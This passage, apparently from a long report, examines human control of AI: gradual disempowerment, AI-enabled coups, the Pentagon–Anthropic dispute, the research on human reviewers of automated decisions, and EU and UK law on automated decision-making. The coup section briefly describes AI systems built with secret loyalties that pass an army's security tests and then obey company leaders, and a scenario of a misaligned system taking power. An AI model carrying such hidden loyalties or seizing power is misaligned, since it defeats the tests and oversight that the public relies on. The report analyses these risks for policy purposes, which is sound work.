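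The argument about culture is more speculative. Communities that adopted very destructive ideas have tended to fail, which limited how far those ideas could spread. AI systems could produce and pass on ideas without depending on any human community. An early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users wrote about it online, their posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate it when given a short prompt. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this did little harm.

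They also consider whether one part of society could correct another. For instance, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but this would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

Society can drift away from what people want even if no AI rebels and each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Ten thousand firms might each be able to switch off their own systems, but any firm that did so alone would lose business to the rest. To stop the drift, they would have to act together, and improved off switches would not help them do that.

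Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and policy, and people who resist automation to lose their positions to people who don't. This explains how opposition might fail, but not why it would fail in every country. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think the outcome less likely, especially if people organise while employers still need them.

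Another objection is that people will still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, relies on this to answer the worry about disempowerment. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is less optimistic. It argues that institutions that depend on human bargaining power protect people only while d + c > s, where d is how much the AI depends on people, c is how much the AI would lose in a conflict, and s is the share of resources that people need. If people no longer do any necessary work, d falls towards zero and their safety depends on c. Laws that were still binding at that point would protect them only if whoever enforced the laws was on their side.

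That model treats the AI as a party with its own goals. The same reasoning seems to apply to a government that owns obedient machines, because automated factories would lower d and an automated army would lower c.

Even so, bargaining power cannot be the only thing that makes governments serve people. Many governments pay pensions to citizens who will never work again. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them, but a country probably needs to have them before those conditions disappear.

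Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that delegation does not permanently disempower people as long as they still have real decision rights, alternatives to the AI system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The benefits office could check that it still has an alternative by processing claims without the software for a week every year.

### Obedient systems in a few hands

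A small group might also take power deliberately. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a plotter with enough capable machines would not need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace people in the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Those systems would pass the army's security tests but obey the company's leaders in a crisis. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone else could.

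In the first case, better technical control makes things worse, because the machines obey the person giving the unlawful orders. With secret loyalties, the army believes it has technical control, but the company's leaders actually have it. So even technical control means little unless we specify who has it.

One objection is that a coup by people may be hard to separate from a takeover by AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily have people control those systems at the same time. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. If so, attempting a coup is a great risk, which might deter a cautious plotter but offers everyone else little reassurance.

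The scenario also assumes that the plotters' opponents are much weaker. If courts, the legislature and several branches of the armed forces had comparable systems from different suppliers, both sides would have obedient machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want capable systems shared among several parties, and want AI developers to make and enforce rules against this kind of misuse. A system that refuses to help with a coup is less obedient to its operator but safer for the public. Someone still has to decide which orders it should refuse, and in 2026 an AI company and the US government went to court after disagreeing about a similar question.

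### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Three days later, the government began to exclude the company.

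Anthropic did not have technical control over what the Pentagon did with Claude. Its limits were only contractual, and it could not enforce them through the software or see directly how the department used the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

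The government's side has a serious argument about democracy, which is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says that the armed forces face operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That is a good answer as long as the government has other suppliers, as Hegseth said it did.

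The courts have disagreed so far. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. A week later, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). On September 25, in a separate case, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under another law. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

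On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would grant it.

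So a person can favour "human control" and support either side. It is harder to tell which side represents the public. Elections give the government a better claim than a company to speak for voters on most military questions. But citizens may need protection from the government when it is watching them, and a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" protects them only as well as the law does. If Amodei was right that the law had fallen behind, the public's remedy would be for Congress to change it. A contract is a poor substitute because the parties can drop a clause without asking anyone else.

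### When legal authority is empty

People who work on technical safety have a strong argument in reply that technical control should come first. Congress could pass an excellent law on surveillance or weapons, but it would achieve little if nobody could make the AI systems comply. An order to shut down a system would likewise have no effect if nobody could shut it down. On this view, arguments about who gives the orders can wait until the systems reliably follow them.

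Recent evidence supports part of this. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a letter to the prime minister on November 30, 2026. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that it found "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also thought the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months.

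Sienicki and Sienicki express the general worry as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at a given time and C_control(t) is people's combined ability to understand, monitor and stop them. Nobody has a common scale for measuring the two, so the equation is only shorthand. They also point out that a growing gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have started with a wide margin. A constant gap could already be dangerous.

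The evidence shows that any public that wants to use powerful AI systems needs technical control of them, but that is not a reason for institutions to wait. Legal authority is weak against a runaway system, but it can be effective earlier, when a company still needs chips, electricity and permission to build. Engineers who think a system is unsafe may also need the backing of a law or regulator to delay its release. If governments decide who may give AI systems orders only after the systems have become reliable, the people who already control them will have an advantage in that debate.

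### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, released the institute's letter as part of a campaign for an international agreement, the proposed "Manchester Compact". He wants the G20 to sign it in November 2027, during Britain's presidency of the group. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, which fall on different sides of the distinction between technical and institutional control:

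- AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is mainly technical, though engineers cannot settle who "we" are.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them. This is institutional, since it needs duties to report and someone to receive the reports.
- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. This is also institutional, though the experts need technical tests that work.
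- The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors. This is mixed. Security engineers can help keep models from thieves, but deciding who counts as a bad actor and what counts as good is political.

The two institutional guardrails mostly concern whether developers have technical control. Under them, the public would learn more about AI systems but gain no say in which decisions to hand over. A country could adopt all four guardrails and still let a minister automate benefits decisions without consulting anyone. Burnham comes closer to public control in his accompanying statement, where he says that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future.

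Burnham will also need other governments to agree. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That is a form of human control, but it depends heavily on one person. If a president used obedient AI systems against the public, this guardrail would offer no protection.

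### What each kind of control needs from the other

Suppose voters elect a legislature that extends benefits to people with chronic fatigue. The new rule helps claimants only if engineers can make the benefits office's software apply it, show that it does, and stop the software if it starts refusing eligible people. The legislature also needs independent evidence, because the company selling the software has an interest in reporting success. Outside evaluators may therefore need access to the system before the office buys it.

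The engineers cannot work out from the software whether a doubtful claim should succeed. They need the legislature to say how bad wrongful refusals are compared with wrongful payments, and claimants to tell them when the rule works badly in practice. They also need someone with the authority to postpone the launch if the tests go badly, because otherwise the system may go live with a serious fault that an engineer has already found.

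## Whether human reviewers change the outcome

Once a benefits system is running, the usual safeguard is a person who checks its outputs one at a time, and many governments require this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents on algorithms in government, 23 of them laws or bills, and found that the documents rarely cite evidence that the check works.

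Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the software's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. They do not define the word precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information herself.

Green finds that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a signature. Officials with real discretion often use it in ways that make decisions worse, and the conditions for meaningful involvement either do little good or are very hard to meet. He also finds that the policies themselves do harm. They reassure legislators and the public, so agencies can adopt software that nobody would accept without a reviewer, and can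 blame the staff who operate it when it fails. Green would rather make agencies justify a system in public before they use it.

A 2016 case from Wisconsin illustrates his complaint. The state's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Under that reasoning, the score can't improve sentences, because it isn't allowed to change them.

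Most of Green's evidence came from older and simpler software than agencies can buy today, so his first finding needs checking against newer studies.

### Too much trust and too little

A caseworker with automation bias might overlook a missing hospital letter because the software raised no alert, which researchers call an error of omission. She might also follow the software's advice to refuse a claim even though the doctor's letter in front of her contradicts that advice, which is an error of commission. Green cites research on London police officers using live facial recognition, who judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

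People can also trust a machine too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) contrasts automation bias with "algorithm aversion", a preference for human judgment despite clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant. According to Green, they also tended to be harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. The two tendencies do not cancel out, because the same reviewer can accept the machine's mistakes and reject its correct answers.

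Which advice people follow may depend on what they already believe. In experiments that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published in 2023, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, so they showed no automation bias. A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow advice that predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether they were told it came from an algorithm or a person.

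In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system also followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. This tendency to follow intuition helps when the software is wrong and the officer is right, but it also means that a fair system will do little to correct a biased officer.

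### An experiment on hiring and lending

The EU's AI Act assumes that human oversight can help prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The participants added up numbers for five minutes, to simulate a job, and played a game in which they could repay or keep money that someone had lent them. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models did not use either characteristic.

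In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third had advice from a fair model, a third from a generic one, and a third had none. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants did at arithmetic or how much that applicant had repaid. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

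The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. So the biased advice changed their choices even though they knew it was biased and could ignore it.

The professionals often didn't follow the models' advice, though. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The results seem to show some of both, since the professionals picked up the models' bias but relied on them too little to benefit from their accuracy.

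Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job, and the models were simple even for 2023. The follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals may be a better guide to real offices. These professionals put their company's interests first when those conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the research for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

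### People and AI together

Even if reviewers make many mistakes, a person and an AI might still do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation on average.

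On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. The same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants produced opposite results on different tasks:

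| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to doubt the AI. If so, human review is unlikely to become more useful as machines outperform people.

Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments, read them and add them to the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results as of October 26, from 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, all involving generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The researchers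 checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so they may have missed some that the agents misread. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models. Still, the pattern was the same in an almost entirely new set of experiments.

Medicine has examples of both success and failure. In a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) contrasts this with a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of 105,934 women. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and reduced scan-reading work by 44%, with no increase in false alarms.

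The Swedish trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. It did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. A benefits office deciding whether to buy the software should likewise compare caseworkers who use it with caseworkers who do not. But to decide whether someone should check every letter afterwards, it has to compare the checked letters with what the software would have sent by itself.

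### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can correct many mistakes and still make the results less accurate. Suppose the benefits software decides 1,000 claims, each with a yes or a no, and gets 50 wrong. A caseworker then reviews every claim. She corrects 30% of the errors, which removes 15, but she also reverses 4% of the 950 correct answers, which adds 38. The total number of errors rises from 50 to 73.

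In general, let e be the machine's error rate, h the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct answers that she reverses. The error rate after review is

e(1 − h) + f(1 − e).

This is lower than e only if

h·e > f·(1 − e).

The left side is the errors she removes and the right side is the errors she adds. Automation bias lowers h, while algorithm aversion raises f. Dividing by (1 − e) gives the highest f at which review still breaks even, which is h·e/(1 − e). For a reviewer who catches 30% of errors, the results are:

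| Machine's error rate | Errors in 1,000 before review | Errors after review, if f is 4% | f must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 172 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 106 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 50 | 73 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 10 | 47 | 0.3% |

The same caseworker would improve a poor system but make a good one much worse. If the system's error rate is 1%, she would have to leave at least 997 of every 1,000 correct answers unchanged to avoid introducing more errors than she corrects. As systems improve, checking every case therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone.

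Some official guidance could make this worse. Green reports that European data protection authorities have warned that if reviewers agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. Frequent agreement is a reasonable sign of rubber-stamping when a system makes many mistakes. But when a system is very accurate, an office that wanted to look independent would have to reverse correct decisions.

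The example depends on several assumptions. It keeps h and f fixed while the machine improves, but they would probably change. The few errors left in a good machine might be so subtle that the caseworker would miss nearly all of them, or so absurd that she would catch them at a glance. She might also learn to trust the machine and reverse fewer correct answers. The calculation assumes that someone knows the right answer to each claim, which may be impossible when the law requires a judgment. It also leaves out anything else she does, such as noticing that the machine keeps refusing people from one village.

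It also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that the 1,000 decisions are all refusals, and that wrongly refusing a sick person is five times as bad as wrongly paying someone. The caseworker rightly overturns 15 refusals and wrongly overturns 38. If each wrongful payment counts as one unit of harm, she prevents 75 units and causes 38, so review is worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors. This is a good argument for letting people appeal against refusals, provided that voters or legislators have decided how much worse a wrongful refusal is.

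### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on her skill, which she might lose if the machine does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting adenomas. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the software was in place, they used it on some days and worked without it on others.

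The researchers compared only the procedures done without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but the drop in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to gain experience with the software, so something else may have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticisms, including that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking and that the number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed. It would be odd for doctors to lose skill without missing more of the most dangerous growths, although these were rare enough that a small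 change would have been hard to detect.

A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which did not differ significantly from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

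The Norwegian study was larger and followed doctors for longer, but it cannot rule out a modest loss, because its results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American after the Polish study that more research was needed to confirm the effect, and that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now". It is still unclear whether experienced doctors lose any skill.

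The evidence is somewhat stronger that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those with access to generative AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. They also did not work significantly faster. In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high school students with unrestricted AI did better on math practice problems but worse than other students once they had to work without it. An AI tutor designed to guide students instead of simply giving them answers avoided most of the harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reports the school experiment, cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

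How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they have it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people who asked for AI help did worse after the help was taken away, though weaker players may have been more likely to ask. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving people feedback on how they were using an AI assistant made them less likely to leave the thinking to it. But it was still hard to get them to perform better alone than people who had never had the AI.

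The benefits office may have more reason to worry about its next generation of caseworkers. Trainees who have only seen finished drafts may never learn to recognize a suspicious refusal the way someone who has assessed claims for twenty years can.

### The moral crumple zone

When review fails, the reviewer is often the easiest person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the organisations that built and chose it.

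Green cites Elish's work in his account of the first known American arrest caused by faulty facial recognition. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition had not failed. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department used it almost exclusively on Black suspects.

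The officers could have looked for other evidence before making the arrest. Green accepts this but holds the chief and the companies more responsible. They had chosen to use a poorly tested system, known to be inaccurate on Black faces, in the large American city with the highest share of Black residents. Disciplining two officers left that system in place for other detectives to use.

Blame can also distort the review. A caseworker who will be punished for missing the software's errors, but never for reversing its correct decisions, has a reason to reverse too many decisions. If the office punishes her for delays instead, she has a reason to approve whatever the software recommends.

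### What makes review better

Reviewers most obviously need time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on a machine's advice, and that people are less likely to follow a machine blindly when they have to answer to others for a decision. A caseworker who has three minutes per file and answers only for her speed is therefore poorly placed to catch errors.

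More time will help a reviewer less if she has only the information the software used. Green draws on an old observation by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it one of the "ironies of automation" that organisations install machines because they outperform people, then ask those people to catch the machines' mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. A reviewer has a better chance if she has information the software lacks, for instance from telephoning the claimant's doctor. This may be why staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors in their software's risk scores. They decided which reports of neglect to investigate and could compare the score with what the caller had told them.

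Another promising method is to have the reviewer record a preliminary decision before she sees the machine's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved the combined result of reviewer and machine. But the reviewer then has to do nearly all the work herself, which removes most of the savings that led the office to buy the software.

Training reviewers is less reliable than its popularity suggests. It can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it, according to the research Green reviews, and Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. Training might work better if it taught reviewers where a particular system fails. Reviewers also learn very little from practice without feedback, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's,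 had turned out well.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations, while *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained itself. Newer models may give more useful explanations. But the *AutoAnalysis* finding is an association across very different experiments, and it concerns how much people improve with AI, not how often they catch its errors.

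*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though this too is only an association. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so both were largely doing the same job. The benefits office could have the software check dates and payroll records while caseworkers judge how an illness affects someone's ability to work.

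Or it could divide the cases. Suppose the software can identify the 100 claims out of 1,000 for which its answers are least certain, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors. The caseworker from the earlier example, who catches 30% of errors and reverses 4% of correct answers, now reviews only those 100. She removes 9 errors and adds about 3, so the total falls from 50 to 44, whereas reviewing all 1,000 claims would raise it to 73. At three minutes each, checking all 1,000 would have taken her 50 hours. In the same time, she can give each of the 100 doubtful claims half an hour, which should help her catch more errors. No one would review the claims containing the other 20 errors, so the office would still need appeals and random checks to find them.

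## Legal rights to human review and duties of oversight

Lawmakers who want people involved in automated decisions can give the person affected a right, such as having someone look at a refusal again. They can also impose a duty on whoever builds or uses the system, such as training the people who watch it. The European Union has done both. The right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, and the duties are in the AI Act of 2024.

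### From a French ban to a European right

In 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978, which opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen. The second article barred public and private bodies from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing that defined their profile or personality, and it set a stricter rule for courts. The third gave everyone the right to know and challenge the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

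The ban covered only decisions based solely on the profile. An official who also considered something else, however briefly, could argue that the ban did not apply. Nearly fifty years later, lawyers still disagree about how much else an official must consider for a decision to fall outside it.

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 spread the idea to every member state, but as an individual right rather than a ban. People could refuse to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing that evaluated things like their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. There were two exceptions. A company could automate a decision about a contract if it gave the person what they had asked for or protected their interests in some other way, such as by letting them give their point of view, though not necessarily to anyone who could change the decision. National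 legislatures could also authorise automated decisions if they added safeguards.

### What Article 22 requires

The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to automated decision-making when three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision about the person.
2. It rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.
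3. It has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as a "solely" automated decision. European data protection authorities advise that human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An organisation that has someone routinely apply the machine's result is still making a solely automated decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this approach to drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded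 that their role was much more than symbolic.

A solely automated decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person have someone there intervene, express their point of view, and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards, which Article 22 does not list.

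The benefits office would normally need such a law, because its claimants have no contract with it and consent means little from someone who needs the money for rent. Article 22 is also stricter about sensitive data, including health data such as the doctors' letters. Without explicit consent, the office can use the letters in a solely automated decision only under a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the claimants. What a refused claimant can demand therefore depends mostly on the law her own legislature passed.

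### When the score is the decision

If a machine produces a score and a person then acts on it, either step might count as the decision. The EU's Court of Justice had to choose between them in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied an unfavourable score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since it only supplied information to lenders.

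In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost every case. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if the person affected never objects.

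In this ruling, the Court considered how much a score influences decisions in practice, which is a better test than whether a person formally signed off. But it did not say how strong the influence must be. If a lender refuses 96 of every 100 applicants with low scores and 10 of every 100 with high scores, the gap may overstate the score's influence, because many people with low scores also have low incomes, which the loan officer can see for herself. Measuring that influence would require giving officers the same files with different scores, and few lenders will do that voluntarily.

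It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation, because SCHUFA sent its scores to independent lenders. A firm that runs software on the benefits office's instructions is usually a processor under the GDPR, and the office remains responsible for the decision. In that case, it is more useful to ask whether the caseworker's review has any real effect on the outcome.

### An explanation the person can use

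People need to know what they are contesting before they can contest a decision. The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the Court of Justice interpreted in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer as insufficiently creditworthy.

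The Court held that the company producing such an assessment must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, but it may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure.

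Explanations of this kind could be very useful in the benefits office. If the software relied on the length of doctors' letters, an honest explanation might be "Your claim would have succeeded with a letter of four pages instead of one," which would give the claimant grounds for appeal. But several changes might each have reversed the result, and the office could choose to mention a less embarrassing one, such as a lower income. A regulator that wanted honest explanations would have to ask for all the changes that mattered most.

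### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there can now make significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, not just a contract, a specific law or consent. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

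British law thus relies more on people complaining after a decision is made. That should work tolerably for a confident customer who has been refused a loan, but it will help less when someone is too ill, or too used to refusals, to complain.

The Act defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the GDPR does, as one without "meaningful human involvement", and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. These could provide a much-needed precise test, or they could let a government that wants to automate benefits decide that three minutes of human involvement is enough.

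The change is smaller for the benefits office than it first appears, because Britain kept tighter restrictions on sensitive data. An office that relies on medical letters would still need either explicit consent or a law that meets a test of substantial public interest, much as it would in France.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own changes in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, reproduced the Commission's wording in a February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). That wording would have replaced the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by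 law or based on explicit consent.

Logically, "not unless A, B or C" and "only if A, B or C" permit the same decisions. The choice of wording still matters in doubtful cases, because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. Losing something called a right might also matter to a claimant, although the paragraph containing the three safeguards would have stayed.

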